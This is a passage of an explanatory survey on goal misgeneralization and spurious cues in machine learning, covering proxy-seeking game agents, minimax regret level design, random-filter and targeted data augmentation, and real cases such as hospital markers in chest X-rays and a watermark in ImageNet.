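The effect of a fixed goal position was harder to correct in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region in each successive experiment. As the region grew, the mice got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

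The contrast with CoinRun may come from the layout of the two games. A mouse can go to the region where the cheese usually is and then look for it. This works well in training if the region is small, but it takes the mouse the wrong way if the cheese is in the opposite corner. In CoinRun, going the usual way takes the agent past the coin. A range or percentage that worked in one game may therefore not work in another.

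A second maze experiment randomized the position of the goal, a yellow diagonal line, throughout training. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the goal's shape and its colour. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

Random placement had removed position as a cue, but colour and shape still always occurred together. The rewards were equally consistent with both, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from its network and learning algorithm. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things. To settle this through training, they would have to decide which they wanted and include rewarded examples that separate colour from shape.

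In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The change in the ratio of keys to chests caused the problem. A designer who had randomized the maze layout and the position of every object could easily think that nothing else needed to vary.

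The game displays the keys the agent is carrying as icons in the top right corner of the screen. In another, unplanned observation, the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these icons. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent probably carried few spare keys then, and this habit would have had little effect on its reward.

Episode length can affect which goal an agent learns. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it. Shields earn no reward, but each one destroys the next monster that touches the agent. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters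 were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### Foreseeing which variety is needed

Langosco and colleagues write that the ordinary variety of their game levels did not prevent these failures, and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but they say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety. They note that people often fail to do this even for image classification, a much simpler problem.

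Their hypothetical example is an assistant that learned to arrange a person's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The person had always met friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the kind of meeting she wants" produced the same bookings. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout the training data, as were the absence of a major world war and the ready supply of clean water in rich countries. Designers could list such features indefinitely, and most would make no difference to a scheduling assistant.

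Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. Moving right is simpler than recognizing a coin, and picking up keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. Designers could use these tendencies to decide which features to vary first. But the tendencies depend on the network and the learning algorithm, and they can differ even within one agent, as the disagreement between the actor and the critic shows.

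Armstrong and colleagues tried to reveal the ambiguity instead of predicting it. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without reward. Their algorithm compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for touching the coin. A person could then choose the right one by looking at a picture representing each. After further training with the chosen function, the agent collected 71.7% of moved coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without any human choice, collected 65.4%.

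This is an attractive use of human judgement, because recognizing the right goal is easier than listing the wrong ones. But the evidence is limited. The company Aligned AI has not made its algorithm public, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also needed levels with moved coins to detect the ambiguity, so somebody had to provide that variation.

### Searching for the revealing levels

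Minimax regret training automatically searches the levels a simulator can produce for revealing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The simpler one tries the current policy on newly generated levels, estimates the policy's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096. The policy trains on levels from this store, so a mouse that always runs to the corner meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere more often than the generator produces them. The second adversary also alters copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret.

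Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing them by lowest score. The program placed walls at random, so the mouse could not reach the cheese in some mazes. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so an adversary that minimizes the score would choose it even though the mouse learns nothing there. The regret is also zero, because no policy can do better.

Every version of the method produced mice that went to the cheese when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of generated mazes, whereas domain randomization had needed about 10%. The best version combined the altering adversary with exact calculations of regret. It worked in all three of the researchers' games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. Training took about twice as long as with domain randomization, mainly because the program had to try out levels that the policy did not train on.

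The exact calculations required a separate program that solved each maze to find the best possible score. Nobody has such a program for turning a Rubik's cube with robot fingers. The more practical version estimated the best possible score from the highest score reached so far in training on that level.

This estimate failed in the game with keys and chests. The revealing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck, and its own record underestimated the best possible score. The agent's regret therefore looked small, and the adversary neglected the levels that would have corrected the agent. In this game, the altering adversary with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization.

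The researchers also tested trained mice on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. With some training methods, the mouse failed at certain positions even though it succeeded at most others. An average score can obscure these failures, just as CoinRun's original test scores did not show that the agents were not pursuing the coin.

Another difficulty arises when the agent cannot see everything it needs to know. For example, some mazes might have two identical doors with cheese behind only one. Opening the right door earns 1, while opening the wrong one earns 0 and ends the game. The best a mouse can do is guess, so its regret is 0.5 however well it is trained. In other mazes, the mouse might make a needless detour to the corner that lowers its score by 0.2. The adversary picks the door mazes because regret is higher there, so the mouse never practises the mazes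 in which it could improve.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning does stall prematurely in this way and proposed an algorithm, ReMiDi, that keeps improving the policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved only a weaker guarantee for agents with incomplete information. This matters for robots, which usually must act without being given the friction or mass of the objects they handle.

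The method also depends on a level generator, or alterations, that can produce revealing mazes. When the generator always put the cheese in the corner, the adversary succeeded by using an alteration, written by a programmer, that moves the cheese. A designer who thought of moving the cheese could have randomized its position from the start, so this success doesn't show that the adversary discovered an unknown nuisance variable. The method is most useful when a simulator can already produce the revealing situation but rarely does, and nobody has realized that the situation matters. That may be common in simulators with hundreds of settings.

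### Experiments built around a known cue

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew before they trained an agent which feature they had tied to the goal. The maze with a fixed goal location came from a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger for producing this kind of failure deliberately, and Matthew Barnett suggested the game with keys and chests in the same year. In the game with cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the mouse six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage it to follow the dish.

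This was the right way to study cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the cue and could vary how often it failed and measure the result. But it also meant that they knew which test to run. A team that has overlooked a variable has no reason to build a test that changes it, as the levels with a moved coin did, and its agent can score well on every test that holds the variable constant.

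Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely such failures are in practice. They suggest running tests that vary features that were fixed during training, and estimating what fraction of those features lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, one such feature is the character's starting position, which is always on the left. This would give a much better idea of the size of the problem, although the estimate would cover only the features that someone had identified.

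## Randomization that does not name the features it changes

Designers cannot list every feature that an agent might come to rely on, so some researchers make random changes without choosing which features to vary. OpenAI's random network adversary altered the movements of a robot hand in this way, and other methods alter the agent's whole input.

### A random layer in front of the agent

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) inserts an extra layer between a game's picture and the agent's network. The layer is a convolution, which computes each value in a new picture as a weighted sum of the values around the same spot in the old one. Each sum covers three by three pixels in three colour channels, so it combines 27 values. The program draws new weights at random before each round of training instead of learning them, so the agent plays the same level in constantly changing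 colours and textures. About one round in ten uses the original picture, because training only on altered pictures can make learning harder.

The researchers also added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = L_policy + β · ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖².

Here, s is the original picture, f(s) is the altered one, and h stands for the values in the network's last hidden layer. L_policy is the usual reinforcement learning loss, computed on the altered picture. The second term is large when the network represents the two pictures differently, so reducing it favours features that the alteration leaves unchanged. The weight β was 0.002. After training, the program makes ten altered copies of each picture and averages the agent's action probabilities over them.

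In the first test, agents trained on a single CoinRun level with one background and then played the same level with other backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which they collected the coin, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Familiar background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 100 | 34.6 |
| Greyscale pictures | 100 | 26.9 |
| Random coloured boxes | 100 | 41.9 |
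| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random layer and second loss term | 100 | 78.1 |

The random layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement on new backgrounds. The second term added 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. In a larger test, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and then played 1,000 levels with the other half. Agents trained with the full method succeeded in 58.7% of the new levels, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with random coloured boxes.

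New backgrounds test whether an agent can still see properly, not whether it has learned a spurious cue for the goal. A test with photographs of cats and dogs comes closer to checking for such a cue. All the dogs in the training set were bright and all the cats were dark, and the test set reversed this. An ordinary network classified 40.3% of the test images correctly, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often relied on brightness. Adding the random layer raised accuracy to 84.4% without anyone having to specify that brightness was the problem. An earlier method that did use this information, and also started from a pretrained network, reached 90.3%.

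Lee and colleagues also compared their method with domain randomization. In a three-dimensional maze, agents scored 55 points after training with one style of walls and floors, 218 with 16 styles, and 358 with one style and the random layer. In a simulated block-lifting task, the scores were 59 with one colour scheme, 169 with 25 schemes, and 357 with one scheme and the random layer. These differences are large, but 16 and 25 are small numbers for domain randomization. The object detectors of Tobin and colleagues needed about 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. The comparison shows that unlimited random filters can outperform a few visual styles, but not how they would compare with a simulator that has thousands of textures.

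### What a random filter cannot change

The filter applies the same weights at every position in the image. It can turn a yellow coin blue or blur its edge, but it cannot move the coin relative to the rest of the level. A filter may shift the whole image, but by no more than one pixel.

The random layer therefore does not change CoinRun's constant coin position. The success rates of 58.7% and 78.1% could come from agents that look for the coin or from agents that simply run to the right.

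The designers' choice of filter determines the nuisance variables, even though they never list them. The filter changes colour, contrast and fine texture, but preserves the position, size and number of objects and the timing and order of events. Two objects of exactly the same colour still match after filtering, apart from effects at their edges. Lee and colleagues point out that this is useful in a puzzle where coloured keys open doors of the same colour.

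Another of their experiments shows how such a list can work against the designers. In a modified CoinRun level, the agent had to collect good coins and avoid bad ones, for example gold and silver coins. The random layer makes colour an unreliable guide, but the agent still learned the task. Lee and colleagues explain that it could use other factors, such as location, and present the result as evidence that the method copes with tasks that depend on colour. However, the layout was the same in training and testing, so the test could not reveal an agent that had only learned where the good coin was. If the coins were swapped, such an agent would collect the wrong one. The randomization would then have discouraged the agent from using colour, which defined the goal, and left it to use location, which only coincided with the goal.

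The random layer can also obscure useful information. CoinRun paints two small boxes in the corner of each picture, and their colours show how fast the character is moving. The random layer recolours these boxes along with everything else, which makes the speed harder to read.

### Random convolutions for photographs

In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with the same kind of filter, but varied its width among 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. One version of the method replaces the original image with the filtered one half of the time, and another blends the two in random proportions. An optional second loss term penalizes disagreement among the network's predictions for three altered copies of the same image.

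Xu and colleagues explain why this preserves shapes by comparing small patches of the image. Two patches from the same wall look alike, while a patch of wall and a patch of sky look different. A random weighted sum roughly preserves these relations, so the wall usually still stands out from the sky in the filtered image. When they measured the difference between pairs of patches in real images before and after filtering, the filter typically multiplied it by between 0.56 and 2.87 for the middle 80% of pairs, so some boundaries become fainter and others sharper.

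Whoever sets the filter's width decides which shapes count as content and which as texture. A filter one pixel wide changes only colours. A wide filter also distorts anything smaller than itself, so it may preserve the outline of a cobbled area but scramble the individual stones.

The method works well when the new images differ mainly in colour and texture. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of white digits on black, and tested it on four other collections. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 72.9% with blended images and the second loss term. A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons recognized objects in sketches 55.3% of the time without random filters and 69.7% of the time with blending. When photographs were the test images and the network was trained on the other three styles, accuracy was almost the same,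 at 86.6% with the filters and 86.8% without them.

Adding the second loss term raised the score on sketches further, to 72.0%, but lowered the score on photographs to 81.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had taught the networks to use texture, which helps with photographs and hurts with sketches. Forcing predictions to stay the same when texture changes removes both the benefit and the harm.

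The loss of accuracy was larger when they trained a network on ImageNet with random filters from the start. They tested it on photographs of 200 kinds of object and on artistic images of the same kinds. The blending version narrowed the gap between the two scores from 55 to 37 percentage points. Little of that was a gain in robustness, because accuracy on photographs fell from 88.2% to 72.7%, while accuracy on artistic images rose only from 33.1% to 35.8%. The version without blending did better on both, scoring 83.7% on photographs and 37.4% on artistic images.

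Xu and colleagues acknowledge that texture can be important, especially for telling similar categories apart. A network that must distinguish two fabrics needs the information that these filters destroy. In the terms of von Kügelgen and colleagues, random filters treat texture as style and shape as content, and people have to know whether that suits the task.

### Swapping values between situations

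Robots and self-driving cars often receive a list of measurements, with or without images. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, tried to break correlations within such lists. In their main example, a car trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, but human activity links the two. A policy that learns this link may fail on a night with heavy traffic.

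Their program picks one measurement at random and replaces its value with a value from another recorded situation. It looks for a situation that differs as much as possible in that measurement and as little as possible in the others, by maximizing

(difference in the chosen measurement)² / (sum of squared differences in the others).

In an invented example, the current situation has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, and the program has chosen brightness. One recorded situation has values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.64/0.01, or 64. Another has values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives 0.64/0.49, or about 1.3. The program takes the brightness from the first and creates a situation with brightness 0.1, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, which is a busy road at night.

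Nobody has driven in this invented situation, so a second network, trained on the recorded data, predicts the next situation and the reward. This network also learns which measurements affect which outcomes, and a penalty on the number of links discourages unnecessary ones. The driving policy then trains on a mixture of real and invented experience.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, each with a correlation that held in training but not in testing. They scaled the scores so that an ordinary agent scored 1 under training conditions. In testing, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and the new method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. The new method had the highest score in every task, and it still scored at least 0.92 under training conditions.

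Adding random noise to the measurements was a poor substitute for swapping their values. In an object-lifting task, an agent trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.31 when the correlation broke, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary agent and 0.98 for the agent trained on swapped values. Noise makes each measurement less precise but leaves the correlation between them largely intact. If traffic is heavier on bright days, for example, noisy readings of brightness and traffic will still tend to rise together.

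Designers do not have to identify the spurious measurement to use this method, which is an advantage over an ordinary list of nuisances. But the method can only swap measurements that are included in the agent's input, and only for values that occur in the recorded data. If the lamp never moves, every recorded situation has the same lamp position, so swapping it changes nothing. The experiments also used only short lists of measurements. In a camera image, the equivalent would be to replace a single pixel, which would not move a shadow.

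A harder problem arises if two features always agree, like the goal feature G and the nuisance U in the section on theory. A swap can put G on the left and U on the right, which is the counterexample that the training data lack. But the reward for this new situation comes from the prediction network, which has trained only on situations where G and U agree and so may link the reward to either. The penalty on links encourages the network to drop one of them, but not necessarily U. If it drops G, the invented experience will teach the agent to follow U. This is the impossibility result of Puli and colleagues again, except that the prediction network is now what lacks the necessary outside knowledge.

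Swapping can also do damage by separating measurements that belong together, such as the positions of a car and its wheels. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes breaks true causal relations. Their method worked well when the program altered between 20% and 70% of the training data, but above 80%, performance fell sharply under both the old and the new conditions.

They write that in domain randomization, "determining which variables to randomize is even harder" than controlling them, because complex systems have so many factors. Their method postpones this decision, but someone still has to choose the measurements that describe a situation, and that choice limits what the program can vary.

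### Protection against other kinds of change

If altering everything at random teaches a general kind of robustness, it should also help with changes that the alteration cannot produce. The evidence that it does is mixed.

In the digit experiments, random filters raised accuracy from 58.9% to 87.8% on digits with colourful backgrounds, but only from 79.3% to 83.4% on handwritten digits from American mail. The mail digits differ from the training digits more in handwriting than in colour, although they also left less room for improvement. Xu and colleagues also tested the same network on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, where the filters raised average accuracy from 88.2% to 91.6%.

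Lee and colleagues tested their agents by making tiny changes to each picture, calculated to make the agent choose a different action. On the single CoinRun level, these changes lowered the success rate from 100% to 61.5% for the ordinary agent, but only to 88.0% for the agent trained with the random layer. In the three-dimensional maze, both kinds of agent lost about half of their score. The team also adapted the method to physical measurements, multiplying each one by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Agents trained this way did better at balancing a pole when its mass and length changed. The physics had stayed constant during training, so in this case the randomization protected against a change it had not itself made.

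In the lifting task with a little random noise, the agents trained on swapped values scored 0.94 and the ordinary agent scored 0.77. With ten times as much noise, the scores were 0.44 and 0.46. As in Xie and colleagues' experiments with the walking robot, protection against one kind of change only sometimes extended to another, so a good result on one kind is weak evidence about others.

### Choosing what to keep

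Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, compared general-purpose alterations with ones that people had designed for particular nuisances. They used three datasets in which the test data came from new places or equipment:

- photographs of wild animals from fixed cameras, with 243 cameras in the training set
- microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour, with three hospitals in the training set
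- recordings of birdsong, with nine microphones in the training set

The background of a wildlife photograph contains both useful and misleading information. The number of trees behind an animal is little help in identifying its species, but an elephant is more likely in a savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. Gao and colleagues therefore cut out each animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species. For birdsong, they pasted calls onto recordings from the same region and varied the sound level. For tissue, they varied the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals.

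These targeted alterations beat the best competing method on all three datasets. Accuracy on the tissue images rose from 75.3% to 90.5%. The other two datasets were measured by F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications and here gives every species equal weight. It rose from 33.3% to 36.5% for wildlife and from 31.8% to 37.8% for birds. The competitors included general-purpose alterations, such as blending two images, and methods designed to find features stable across cameras or hospitals. Most of the methods designed to find stable features did worse than ordinary training on the wildlife photographs.

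The researchers also tested an alteration that destroys useful background information. Pasting animals onto any background, regardless of habitat, scored 34.7%, compared with 36.5% for suitable backgrounds and 30.2% for no alteration. For birds, the scores were 33.7%, 37.8% and 27.8%. Preserving the habitat added a few points, but more than half of the improvement came from changing the background at all. Even when habitat was ignored, the method scored higher than the best general-purpose alternative.

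Pasting, like placing a goal at random, handles background features that nobody has listed. But it requires an outline of the animal, and everything inside the outline is copied too. If one camera tints its pictures green, a leopard cut from them will keep the tint on its new background.

Gao and colleagues explain the results with a simple linear model. Each camera has some useful background features and some spurious ones. Let D be the number of training cameras and p the number of background features of both kinds. Let E be the extra error of a model that ignores the background entirely, compared with the best possible model. With unlimited photographs from each camera and fewer cameras than features, they prove that:

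- ordinary training has an expected extra error of at least E · (1 − D/p)
- general-purpose alterations, such as flipping images, have the same lower limit, because they do not change the features that distinguish the cameras
- randomizing all background features gives an extra error of E, however many cameras there are
- randomizing only the spurious features gives an extra error that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D, once there are enough cameras for the number of useful features

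In their simulations, there were 5 useful background features and 500 spurious ones. With 100 cameras, the first formula gives an extra error of at least 80% of E. More photographs from the same cameras do not lower this minimum, because a model can identify each camera by its spurious details and associate it with the animals that live there. Randomizing those details leaves only the 5 useful features to learn about, and 100 cameras provide much more information about 5 features than about 505.

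The model assumes designers know which features are useful and which are spurious. Without that knowledge, they have to choose between leaving spurious cues in place and removing useful information. Removing useful information can be the better choice when data are scarce. In simulations with only 5,000 examples and few cameras, randomizing the whole background did better than ordinary training, but it fell behind as the number of cameras grew.

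Targeting helped less with a large pretrained model. Gao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with CLIP, which had already been trained on a vast collection of captioned images. Targeted alterations raised its accuracy on tissue from new hospitals from 96.0% to 97.1%, and its wildlife score from 43.5% to 45.5%. CLIP without these alterations still scored higher on both datasets than the original networks did with them. The networks also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that very broad data can provide some of the variation that designers would otherwise have to add by hand, although they would not learn from this which variables the data covers.

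## Cases in which a model used a cue nobody had listed

In the cases below, the cue was already in the data and researchers came across it later, whereas in the game experiments they had tied a cue to the goal on purpose and then tested for it. The models here analyse photographs and medical scans instead of controlling robots, and none trained in a simulator. The cases are still relevant to domain randomization because careful teams missed a cue even though they had tried to anticipate problems or had plenty of varied data.

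### Colour fringes from camera lenses

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros tried to teach a network about objects without using labels. Their program cut one square patch from a photograph and a second from one of the eight neighbouring positions, and the network had to predict which position the second patch came from. Recognizing a cat's ear and nose makes this easier, so the researchers expected the task to teach the network about objects and their parts.

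The researchers foresaw some ways to solve the task without recognizing anything. The network could match lines and textures across the border between touching patches, so they left a gap of about half a patch's width. Long lines that crossed the gap might still reveal the answer, so they also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

The network still learned another shortcut, which was to use colour fringes produced by the camera lens. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, and in some cameras this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. The result is faint green and magenta fringes that vary with the distance and direction from the centre. A network that detects them can work out where in the photograph each patch came from, which makes the task trivial. The variety of the 1.3 million training photographs did not help, because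 the fringes are a reliable guide to position in any photograph that has them.

Doersch and colleagues discovered the problem while examining which patches the network treated as similar. Some matching patches had different contents but came from the same place in their photographs. The researchers then trained a network to predict a patch's position directly. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. This comparison overstates the network's overall accuracy because it covers only its best images. But the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321 when the researchers removed the difference between green and magenta, which supports their explanation.

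To remove it, they treated each pixel's colour as a vector p = (red, green, blue) and replaced it with

p − a · (a·p)/6, where a = (−1, 2, −1).

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes the grey (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The team also tried a kind of randomization, deleting two of the three colour channels from each patch at random, and this worked about as well.

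Both remedies discard a lot of colour. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead proposed separating colour from brightness and blurring only the colour, which weakens the thin fringes but preserves larger patches of colour. All three remedies are simple, but nobody could have chosen them before noticing the fringes.

### X-rays that identified the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

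The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources together. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on Indiana images.

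The combined score was higher than the score for either source because a network can do well on the mixture by recognizing the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861.

A network trained to recognize which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the source. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

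Training at a single hospital would not remove such cues either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner could help predict it.

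A network can recognize the hospital, but a pneumonia detector may not use that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training sources | AUC in Indiana |
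|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the networks did on new images from those hospitals. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. Their scores on images from Indiana fell as the difference grew, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

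Equalizing the rates makes the hospital independent of the disease, as in the nuisance-randomized distribution of Puli and colleagues. The token, the compression and every other trace of the hospital then stop predicting the disease, and the researchers needed only a record of where each image came from. Cues that vary within a hospital, such as the scanners in different departments, can still predict the disease.

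A model can also use a cue that is an effect of the disease itself. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. A network could learn to look for the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, testing at a new hospital might not reveal the problem.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a classifier to be invariant to one cue, whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It did better than an ordinary classifier at outside hospitals. But the researchers had to identify this cue beforehand, and the classifier could still use many other traces of the hospital.

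### Race in scans where experts cannot see it

A model can also use a cue that researchers try and fail to identify. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Clinical experts cannot do this, and the researchers knew of no reliable sign of race in such images. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC was still at least 0.96 when the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another.

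The researchers then tested the obvious explanations, with these results:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Different rates of disease | Predict race from the disease labels alone | 0.61 at most |
| Different rates of disease | Use only X-rays with no disease finding | 0.93–0.94 |
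| Denser bones | Cap the brightness of the X-ray to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |

To find which part of the image carried the information, they also divided chest X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square hardly affected the score. A single square was often nearly as good as the whole image, although the bottom middle one scored only 0.60. When the researchers filtered out the coarse structure, the networks still did well on pictures that radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays.

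Differences in equipment are a less likely explanation here than in the pneumonia case. Results carried over between hospitals, and according to Banerjee and colleagues, two of the collections came from places that imaged all patients in the same way. However, each test rules out only one explanation, and a network could combine small differences in body size, bone, disease and equipment. The researchers did not find the cue, and they acknowledge that such a combination might explain the result.

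Most of these networks were trained specifically to predict race, so their results show what information the images contain, but not what a diagnostic model uses. In an experiment that came closer to answering that question, the researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The retrained network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the frozen layers had kept information about race although they had not been trained to predict it.

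Banerjee and colleagues conclude that models are likely to use such information in their decisions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show it, because the original last layer might not have used the information. A direct test would require changing the cue for race without changing the signs of disease, and nobody can do that without knowing what the cue is.

For the same reason, designers cannot randomize the cue in the image. But medical records often include patients' race, so designers can compare a model's errors between racial groups without knowing how the model recognizes race. Banerjee and colleagues recommend looking for bias in this way and training models to equalize outcomes, because removing the information about race would probably ruin the images for diagnosis.

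### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain many useful features that people cannot perceive. They start from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. They propose that these changes often alter real but fragile features of the data, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the network.

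In their definition, a feature f turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

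To show that such features exist, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For instance, they imperceptibly changed a picture of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After doing this for the whole set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

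In one version, the program chose each new label at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. Gabriel Goh later found that a small part of this accuracy could come from visible features that the changes had slightly strengthened.

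That objection does not apply to the other version, which changed labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". Visible features then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would call every real dog a cat. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned something about cats from changes that people cannot see.

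Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that do not involve a real feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one network. But the new network would not have learned to classify ordinary photographs from blind spots of the old one alone.

The imperceptible features in this experiment predicted the right answer in ordinary test photographs, so they are not necessarily spurious. But designers cannot list everything a network might use just by looking carefully at images. The same limit applies to images from a simulator and to data produced by another model, which can carry hidden signals.

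Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to mislead it, discourages the network from using fragile features. Designers have to specify which changes count as small, but they do not have to name the features. The method does little to stop a network from relying on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, because a small change cannot remove the token.

### A watermark in a familiar dataset

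In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found a cue in ImageNet, one of the most studied image collections. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a pale Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or a contact person there, but none of the carton pictures in its validation set do. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, recognized only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall, and maps of the image regions that influenced its predictions highlighted the watermark.

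The researchers then added a similar watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. All 19 models in their main comparison lost accuracy overall and improved on cartons. These included versions of CLIP, which had been trained on captioned images from the web and never on ImageNet. Web image collections also contain watermarked cartons, so the extra data included the same cue.

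The training set that Doersch and colleagues used dates from 2012, so the watermark went unreported for about a decade even though a person can see it. In the other cases, too, people found the cue only because somebody noticed an odd result or tested the model at another hospital. These reports show that unlisted cues exist, that networks use at least some of them, and that even experts can be slow to find them.

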